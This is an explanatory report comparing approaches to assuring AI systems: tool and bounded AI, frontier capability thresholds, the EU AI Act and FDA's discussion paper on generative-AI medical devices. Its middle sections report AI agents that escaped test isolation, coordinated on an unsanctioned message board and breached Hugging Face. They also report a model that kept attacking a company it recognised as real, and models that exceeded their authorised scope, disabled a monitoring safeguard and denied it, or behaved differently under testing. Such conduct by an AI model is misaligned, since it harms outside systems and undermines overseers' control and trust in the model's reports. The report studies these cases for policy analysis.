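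ARIA has since changed the plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann writes that the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical domains. ARIA says it redirected effort away from the programme's second technical area, machine learning, in late 2025 and expanded the first, which covers tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. It now plans to apply these tools mainly to cybersecurity. Ammann directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor. In October 2026, ARIA was still inviting applications but expected to fund only a few projects.

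ARIA cites the rapid advance of frontier AI as its reason. In an interview that November, ARIA (2025) said that the programme needed to make an impact sooner and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, can be made meaningfully secure. ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs faster and cheaper.

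Proofs about software are easier than proofs about a power grid or a patient, because engineers can define exactly what each instruction does. If the new plan succeeds, it will show that AI can lower the cost of assuring programs, but not whether anyone can afford a good enough world model of a hospital ward.

### Tools that leave the action to people

The older idea of "tool AI" limits a system's actions. In a 2012 post that Mateusz quotes, Holden Karnofsky compared a tool to Google Maps. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but the tool explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable system would be far safer as a tool, because it would have no overarching aim and no reason to trick the person reading its answer.

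Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, have revived the idea as a policy. In his 2024 post *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposed developing tool AI as fast as possible and allowing every tool that meets national safety standards. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would place the heaviest duties on those systems and encourage tools that lack at least one of the three.

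A tool in this sense can be a broad model. A chatbot that can answer questions about all of medicine but can't place an order would qualify under Karnofsky's definition, and its maker would still face the open-ended list of hazards that comes with general knowledge. The maker wouldn't need evidence about what the system might do unsupervised, but would need new evidence that the people reading its advice can catch a wrong insulin dose.

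### Why users give tools more autonomy

The best-known objection comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win out over tools because they will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down. An agent can also improve its own thinking by choosing which data to gather and which calculations to run, instead of relying on what people give it.

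A LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose a hospital manager asks a planning tool for the best way to shorten a waiting list with the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it run the bookings. The tool doesn't need a desire for power to suggest this, and the manager has a good reason to agree.

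*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems may become agents even if nobody intends it, because training a system to be more effective also makes it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them. Events have clearly supported Gwern on this commercial point. His claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models got most of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, without taking actions, but developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make them good at long tasks.

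Drexler supports bounded systems but accepts that speed favours AI control of "tactical" actions. He argues that quality matters more in strategic planning, where a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options, and senior people will probably want to keep their authority. He also accepts agents if they are stable and have bounded tasks. Mateusz would likewise let a system act freely within a narrow domain. He thinks this reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. Tegmark and Aguirre want governments to set the rules, so their case for bounded systems doesn't depend on tools winning in the market.

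These replies make a stronger case for bounded agents than for tools that never act. If the hospital can have an agent that only handles bookings, it has less reason to want a general one. The booking agent's maker then has to assure a system that acts without approval, but its actions are few and easy to list.

### What happens when services work together

Bounded services can also become general when someone connects them. Suppose one service reads email, another looks up suppliers and a third makes payments. Each may pass its own tests, but together they may pay a fraudster who sent a convincing invoice. With 20 such services, there are 190 possible pairs, as well as larger groups.

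Drexler warned that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and said there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The services he proposes could even make a dangerous general agent easier to build. But he thinks developers can avoid bad combinations of stable components more easily than they can confine an agent that rewrites itself. They can inspect what passes between components, and no component can pass on information it doesn't have. Separately built services can also check each other's work.

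In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose combining agents in a legible way while deliberately limiting each one's abilities, resources and opportunities to act. For instance, one component might write code and another check it, with only a third permitted to run it.

This may well make a combined system safer than a single general agent, but it reduces the evidence needed by less than the component tests suggest. As Mateusz notes, the effects that matter are those of the joint system, and software built around a model can expand its abilities as well as restrict them. A hospital that joins an approved dose calculator to an approved booking agent therefore needs a new assurance argument for the pair, covering how each will handle the other's mistakes.

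## The case for assuring what a general model can do, whatever its stated use

Suppose regulators approve every product built on one language model, each for a single bounded use: the lease summariser, the diabetes app and the hospital's booking agent. Each maker has a sound safety case that relies partly on filters, instructions and contracts. Most of those safeguards no longer apply if a thief copies the underlying model, and the thief can use it to plan a cyberattack. Some researchers therefore want developers to assess what the most capable general models can do, whatever their approved uses. They accept that rules for particular uses are valuable but think they don't address some of the gravest dangers.

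### Unexpected abilities, imperfect safeguards and copies

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out this position in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It covers "frontier AI" models, meaning general models capable enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Such a model might evade human control, carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Models in use in 2023 didn't appear to have these abilities, but Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

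Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved suddenly. Some researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Even if an ability grows slowly, testers can miss it, and no one can test for every task a general model might do. Abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step, and a customer can connect a model to a search engine or train it further on specialist data.

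Developers also find it hard to control a model once many people can use it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find ways around the refusals. The same output, such as persuasive copy, may be harmless when a company uses it and harmful when a propagandist does. And a developer can't easily design a safeguard against an ability it hasn't discovered.

Finally, models spread. A frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Competitors also reproduce one another's results, often within a year or two. Someone may also steal a model before its developer releases it.

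A medical regulator can inspect hospitals and device makers, but criminals and hostile governments won't seek its approval before using a model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards for developing frontier models as well as using them, along with requirements to report to regulators and possibly a licensing system.

Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their proposal, even dangerous ones. They think more targeted laws suit such cases, because people who build a dangerous narrow model usually know what they are building. In one experiment, researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The experiment also exposes a weakness in the case for single-task systems, because although a narrow chemistry model can't give bad legal advice, its gravest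 danger may lie within chemistry.

### Thresholds set by ability

AI companies have since written this approach into their safety policies. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

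OpenAI's policy, for example, sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and suitable security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards against severe harm during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Like the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, these policies start from a few catastrophic harms instead of a list of uses. This partly answers Heidy Khlaaf's objection that general models have too many applications to assess.

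Companies can rewrite their policies, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has replaced the version of its policy that METR examined. Some governments have therefore put parts of this approach into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities are great enough. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that such a model can pose threats regardless of its intended use. Stating a narrow purpose may keep a system out of the high-risk class, but it doesn't by itself exempt a model from the systemic-risk duties.

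Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and market reach. It presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear which combinations of the other criteria would lead to designation.

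Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and calls for signatories to define risk tiers based on what a model can do.

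The Act may still not cover a model that its developer never sells. Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own research might have few of these duties.

### Which hazards a use limit removes

Use limits work well against some hazards and not at all against others:

| Hazard | Example | Does a use limit remove it? |
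|---|---|---|
| Error within the approved task | A diabetes app records a glucose reading wrongly, and the insulin dose rises | No, but a bounded use makes the error easier to find and guard against |
| Deliberate misuse | A customer uses a coding assistant to attack a company | Only if a technical limit holds, since a criminal will ignore a written one |
| Theft or release of the model | Someone copies the weights and runs the model on other computers | No, because the provider's filters, monitoring and contracts stay behind |
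| Harm during training, testing or internal use | An agent breaks into another company's systems during a test | No, because no approved use exists yet |
| Action outside the authorised scope | A booking agent opens patient records that nobody asked it to open | Only if other software blocks the action, since an instruction works only when the model follows it |

For misuse, the value of a limit depends on how bad a single failure would be. If a filter lets through one forbidden request in 1,000, that may be acceptable when the result is that the diabetes app answers a question about a rash. But someone seeking help with a weapon can keep trying, and 1,000 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A later section considers whether providers can instead restrict access to the dangerous abilities.

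The difference between limiting a model's use and building a narrow model is clearest when the model is stolen. Someone who steals a general model with a filter gets everything the general model can do, including what the filter was meant to block, while a stolen model that can only analyse transmission shafts is useful only for that.

### Harm before anyone has approved a use

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had few real cases of harm during development to cite. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack computer systems got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could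 do.

OpenAI had set the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to share their findings and coordinate an attack that lasted several days. OpenAI thinks impossible tasks contributed. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Most already had the answer they needed, but continued in order to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the test didn't use.

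The first message dates from 12 May, during a training run, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. In early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system without understanding what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

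Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the explanation of what happened in training during May comes mainly from the company. The agents also took only credentials and a limited amount of private data, which is far less harm than the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to address.

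Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

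Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, but not all. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real in its written reasoning, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic also notes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Those safeguards are a form of use limit, and Anthropic had switched them off for the tests.

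Both companies' incidents support the claim that harm can come before any approved use, but they also pose a problem for the capability school, because the harm occurred during capability tests. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try. Supporters of one-use assessment could reasonably treat laboratory testing as a use, with stated conditions such as no internet access and no contact between agents. An assessor would then ask what would happen if one of those conditions failed. Both companies are now strengthening isolation and monitoring, which are controls of this kind. However, a regulator that reviews only finished products would not have asked for an assessment of laboratory testing.

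The incidents also raise doubts about where companies set their thresholds. In September, OpenAI announced that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026). If the model that attacked Hugging Face was below that level, OpenAI's threshold for full safeguards during development was too high to prevent the attack.

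On 20 September, an agent in another training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the agent to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, eight days had passed between the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

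### A model that exceeds its authority

Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reported what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

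A threshold for dangerous abilities might not catch this fault. A booking agent needs no knowledge of weapons or hacking to open another clinic's records when its own clinic has no free appointments. Its developer has to test what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The EU code of practice lets signatories include a model's propensities when they define tiers of risk.

The fault may also be hard to separate from something customers want. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles.

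An incident in Australia illustrates how this could make a narrow statement of purpose ineffective. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* (2026), which relays a Live Science report, describes an OpenAI agent assigned to research government spending on healthcare. On 18 June, after meeting obstacles, the agent gained access to a Medicare statistics service and three other government systems. The service held aggregate figures, separately from individual claims. Research into public spending would look harmless on any list of intended uses, and an assessor might well have checked only whether the figures were accurate.

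The same article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic agents. That rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary work, because some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set. But released models have also exceeded their authority in ordinary work. In October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard during an internal coding task at OpenAI and then denied doing so, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* (2026).

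### Why a capability test can't approve a use

Safety engineers who assess one use at a time reply that an ability isn't a hazard by itself. McDermid and colleagues, who favour combining "upstream" and "downstream" work, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to disable it before they start work. A general test of the robot's strength and skill wouldn't show the need for either safeguard.

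They also doubt that anyone can easily assess a component without knowing where it will go. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, or several other combinations, and analysing them all was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model can go into far more products than a motor can.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for frontier models. In many of these, the researchers argue that a model is safe to release because its developer has tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on design decisions made throughout development, not just on the absence of crashes in testing.

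This criticism has become more serious as tests have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring the ability out.

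Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. It could cover, for instance, changes to training that limit what a model learns about biological weapons. The capability school largely agrees, since it also wants someone to examine a model before it has an approved use. The two disagree more about what the examination can establish. Even if tests showed beyond doubt that a model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, the diabetes app might still mistake a patient's "fifteen" for "fifty".

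McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case that would join the two kinds of evidence. One part would cover the general model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. Others would cover a model trained for a particular purpose, the system around it, and ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. Findings about the general model could help assessors of a particular use decide what to test. For example, if the app's maker used a second copy of the same language model to check the first, both might make the same mistake, and assessors could look for such mistakes where the model is known to be weak.

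A developer could spread the cost of the general assessment over every product built on its model, and each product's maker could pay for evidence about its own use. Narrowing the intended use would reduce only the maker's cost. The diabetes company can test how its agent records glucose, but it can't inspect the developer's training runs or guard its copy of the weights, so it would have to rely on the developer's evidence about training and security.

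## The case for approving general competence and leaving the use to the user

A hospital doctor might ask a general-purpose model to check a drug interaction, summarise a referral letter and suggest causes for a low sodium level, all in one morning. If the FDA assessed one use at a time, each of these might need its own approval, as might every use the maker had not foreseen. Supporters of competency assessment would test the model's general ability in a field, much as medical boards examine physicians, and approve it on that basis without requiring proof for each use.

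A physician passes her examinations, works under supervision for some years, and then treats thousands of patients whose exact circumstances the examinations never covered. She doesn't need separate licenses to treat rashes, back pain and chest pain, and she may prescribe drugs off-label. Approving an AI tool separately for each use would be slow, and the number of uses grows quickly. A tool that handles 50 common complaints in 10 groups of patients covers 500 combinations, and pairs of complaints add another 12,250. If the maker sought approval only for the most common of these, the doctor would lose the tool's help with unusual cases, where she may need it most.

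Keeping a conversational product to a narrow use may also be impractical. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA thinks open-ended inputs and changes to the model, prompts and guardrails make a product's intended use harder to confine.

### FDA's discussion paper

FDA set out a version of this approach in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA describes the approach as "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". It stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

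The agency would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from software that only informs, through software that directs the user towards an action, to software that acts under a clinician's supervision or entirely alone. The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

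| What the software does | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker couldn't move its product to a safer part of the grid by rewording the product's advice. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA regards advice as more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or adds "talk to your doctor". FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Software for patients may count as riskier than the same software for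 doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

The device's position on the grid would affect how much evidence the maker needs. The first kind is benchmarking, or repeatable tests outside the clinic. FDA lists ten elements that makers can choose from. Three concern safety: whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its scope when a user presses it to go further, and indicates when it is uncertain. Four concern clinical skill, including whether it asks the right follow-up questions and calculates doses correctly. Two cover reliability, both when questions are repeated or reworded and across patient groups, such as people with different accents. The last applies only to agents, which should stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible. A device can also fail by being too cautious, such as by refusing reasonable questions or sending everyone to hospital.

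The second kind of evidence is clinical confirmation, which is needed because a device that does well on benchmarks may still do badly with real patients. FDA suggests five methods, from least to most rigorous: running the device on past patients' data, running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, testing it with actors playing patients, asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which follows new patients. FDA says it might not require a prospective study every time.

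FDA hasn't settled how good the results would have to be. The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The law firm WSGR notes that FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a delayed appointment or nothing. By that last standard, a device too weak for a teaching hospital might still be good enough for a town without a doctor.

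Many device makers will buy their model from another company and know little about how that company trained it. FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. The filing would cover the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, guardrails and commitments to give notice of updates. This could give the diabetes company in the previous section some of the evidence it can't gather itself. But FDA would not be approving the model for any use by accepting the filing. It also recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

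After release, the maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring.

FDA would assess the finished device for its intended use, and a device that operated outside that use would do badly on one of the ten elements. The agency has adopted medicine's way of testing physicians without giving devices the freedom physicians have once they pass. Its approach could still make broader claims feasible. A company might seek approval for "advice on common complaints in adults" and support the claim with evidence on a sample of complaints, whereas assessing each use separately would require evidence on every complaint.

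### Software that FDA leaves to the doctor

FDA already lets users decide how to use some software without testing the software's competence. Under US law, certain programs that advise health professionals are not medical devices, provided the professional can review the basis for the advice herself. FDA updated its reading of this rule in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that FDA considers, among other things, how far a professional can independently evaluate the output and act on it.

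The new guidance mainly changes how FDA treats programs that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2022 guidance treated these as devices. FDA now generally doesn't enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

The guidance treats the doctor as the safeguard. If a program suggests an antibiotic and cites the guideline it relied on, she can look it up. The safeguard is weaker when she has four minutes per patient, or when the program gives a fluent explanation with an error only a specialist would notice. The maker can also easily lose the exemption. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a single marketing claim can change a product's regulatory status even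 if the technology stays the same.

### What an examination predicts

An exam in medicine tests a small part of what a physician has to do, but it is useful because people who pass it tend to share many abilities it doesn't test. Someone who can explain how to treat heart failure will almost certainly notice that a patient has turned grey, give the same answer if a colleague rephrases the question, and recognize that a dose of 5,000 tablets is a typing error. Examiners leave these abilities untested because they know from long experience which abilities tend to occur together in people.

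There is no comparable basis for assuming this about a language model, and some evidence suggests the opposite. We usually expect a person's professional skill and sense of their own authority to develop together, but GPT-6.1 Astra's skill improved while its sense of its authority got worse. A more basic problem, which Bengio and colleagues warned of, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. These findings come from general testing and not from medicine, so they don't show how often a clinical tool would fail in this way, but they are enough to make a high score poor evidence about untested abilities.

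Published benchmarks have further weaknesses. FDA acknowledges that the questions may have been in a model's training data, that many models may score too high for the test to distinguish them, and that the questions may not represent real patients. WSGR observes that prompts, information retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can affect a device's performance, so results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to establish that the device is competent. Unlike a physician, who remains competent when her hospital changes its software, a device may become incompetent when its maker changes a prompt.

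The FDA's proposal seems to allow for much of this. It would test directly for abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as answering a reworded question consistently. That makes the assessment more reliable, but also longer and less like the examination that was supposed to replace it.

The comparison also leaves out much of what makes physicians trustworthy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a model that includes supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting as well as licensure. A physician can also lose her licence. She treats only her own patients, so a mistaken belief about a drug may put a few hundred people at risk before a colleague corrects her. A widely used device with the same error may repeat it in thousands of clinics on the same day.

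### Savings and new costs

A competency assessment would save the most work where products overlap. Ten companies with medical chatbots could use the same tests for emergencies and drug interactions instead of each designing its own, and reviewers could compare the results. A model developer could submit one filing for all ten. When the developer updated the model, each company could rerun the tests and compare the scores with its earlier ones. Some companies would avoid a prospective study.

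But a broad claim leaves less evidence for each task. Suppose that clinicians review 3,000 outputs from a general medical adviser and find no dangerous errors. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for that mix of questions. If the outputs cover 50 tasks equally, however, each task has only 60, which is enough to rule out only error rates above about 5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for every task, the maker would need 150,000 reviews, which is 50 times as many and brings back the cost of assessing each use separately.

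Supporters could reply that the tasks share skills, so success on one is evidence about the others. A physician's examination relies on the same assumption, but this is the part of the analogy with the least support for models. Makers could reduce the number of reviews by concentrating on the most dangerous tasks, as FDA's grid encourages.

Testing and monitoring add other new costs. Someone has to keep test questions secret and replace them when they leak, and FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold them. The clinicians who judge the answers have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Innolitics hopes that language models can do most of the judging, with people marking perhaps 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, but someone then has to test how well the models judge. Monitoring costs money for as long as the product is on sale.

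Innolitics nevertheless favours collecting more of the evidence after release and less before it. It argues that a study before release can bankrupt a company and covers only one version of a model, whereas monitoring finds failures that no one could have predicted. The firm sells services to device makers and has campaigned for this change since 2024, though its point about versions is good. But patients are exposed to these failures before anyone discovers them. That may be acceptable for advice about acne cream, but a clinician who reviews a sample of last month's conversations will be too late to help someone who stayed at home with a heart attack on the device's advice.

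### Objections and next steps

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, supports the two-axis grid as a way of thinking about risk but rejects broad claims of general "competency". The Chamber wants makers to show how a device performs on specified clinical tasks under a defined intended use, where it performs badly, and what they will do about it. Its members include device makers and model developers, so this isn't simply a demand for stricter rules. The Chamber also worries that a small change in a device's place on the grid could greatly change the maker's burden.

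The Chamber's list of tasks, which includes gathering information from the patient, choosing treatments and recognising when to seek help, looks a lot like FDA's ten elements, so the two sides could run many of the same tests. They would differ over a device that passed on chest pain, rashes and headaches and was then asked about dizziness. A supporter of general competence would count the earlier results as some evidence that the answer is safe, while under the Chamber's approach the maker could make claims only about the tasks it had tested.

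Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the ordinary checks that a product meets its specification and its users' needs. Her more serious objection is that FDA doesn't explain how makers should write the specification for a device whose outputs vary. Without a specification, they have no basis for deciding what counts as a pass. A narrow use makes the specification easier to write, as it does for the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

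Commentators also disagree about whether the approach needs new legislation. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that it almost certainly does. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit within existing processes and that only the monitoring may need new powers. She adds that FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

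FDA received more than 500 conflicting comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. A similar split had appeared after an FDA meeting in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, considered FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

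Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", with both general and more specific documents. That could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Congress may act in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and would define which health AI products the agency oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. He is taking comments until 1 December.

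## How much a narrower claim saves

Supporters of one-use approvals and of competency assessment both hope to make proof affordable. Which method costs less depends on how a maker's costs change as it removes conditions from a claim, and some costs hardly change.

### Where the savings come from

The maker of the motorway car removes hazards, such as a child running out between parked cars, by leaving town streets out of its claim. For each hazard removed, engineers have one less problem to analyse, safeguard to build and set of tests to run.

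The number of combinations to test falls faster, because each condition multiplies the total. Suppose ten conditions matter to the car, such as rain, light and traffic, and engineers divide each into five bands. That makes 9,765,625 combinations. If the maker fixes five of the conditions at a single band each, 3,125 remain.

An authority may also demand less rigour for a narrower claim, since authorities tend to want stronger evidence when a failure would hurt more people. The narrower claim may qualify the product for a cheaper approval route. The maker may also be able to base the claim on a small part of the system, so that only this part needs the most expensive evidence. UpDoc seems to do this by leaving the insulin dose to fixed logic.

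A maker can get some of these savings without the others. A company that drops Spanish from its diabetes app has less to test, but a wrong dose is as dangerous as before, so the required rigour stays the same.

### Counting the trials

The simplest calculation for a very reliable product assumes that every test succeeds. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95 per cent confidence, the maker needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

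$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests without a failure.

Suppose a company sells software that reads medical images, and its claim has to hold separately for every combination of five patient groups, three cameras and four clinics. Each of the 60 combinations needs its own 2,995 tests, which makes about 180,000 in total. If the company limits the claim to two patient groups, one camera and three clinics, there are only six combinations, which need about 18,000 tests.

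In practice the company would probably need more tests, because even a very safe product sometimes fails, and a combination with one failure needs about 4,700 tests instead of 2,995. If the software's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, the company could expect about 18 failures in the 180,000 tests for 60 combinations, with practically no chance of having none. With six combinations, it could expect about two failures and would have a one in six chance of having none.

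### When pooling removes the saving

The tenfold saving arises because the claim has to hold separately in each combination. If the company claims only that the average failure rate across all its users is below 1 in 1,000, it can test 2,995 cases drawn at random from across that whole group. It needs the same number whether the users fall into 60 combinations or six, so narrowing the claim saves no tests.

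As with the skin-cancer classifier, though, an average can hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose the software fails on 5 per cent of images in one of 60 equally common combinations and never fails in the others. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,200, so the claim is true, but patients in that combination face 50 times the stated limit. An average may be enough for a law firm's lease summariser, because the firm will use it on many leases and the errors will even out. But a patient on insulin belongs to one group and uses one meter, so a low failure rate among other patients doesn't help her.

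To pool results, a maker also has to know how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats but only 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94 per cent in a test on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent if those numbers were reversed. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it would be 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock therefore wants developers to add probabilities to an ODD's description, so that testers can draw cases in realistic proportions. A maker that proves its claim separately in every combination of conditions can skip much of this work.

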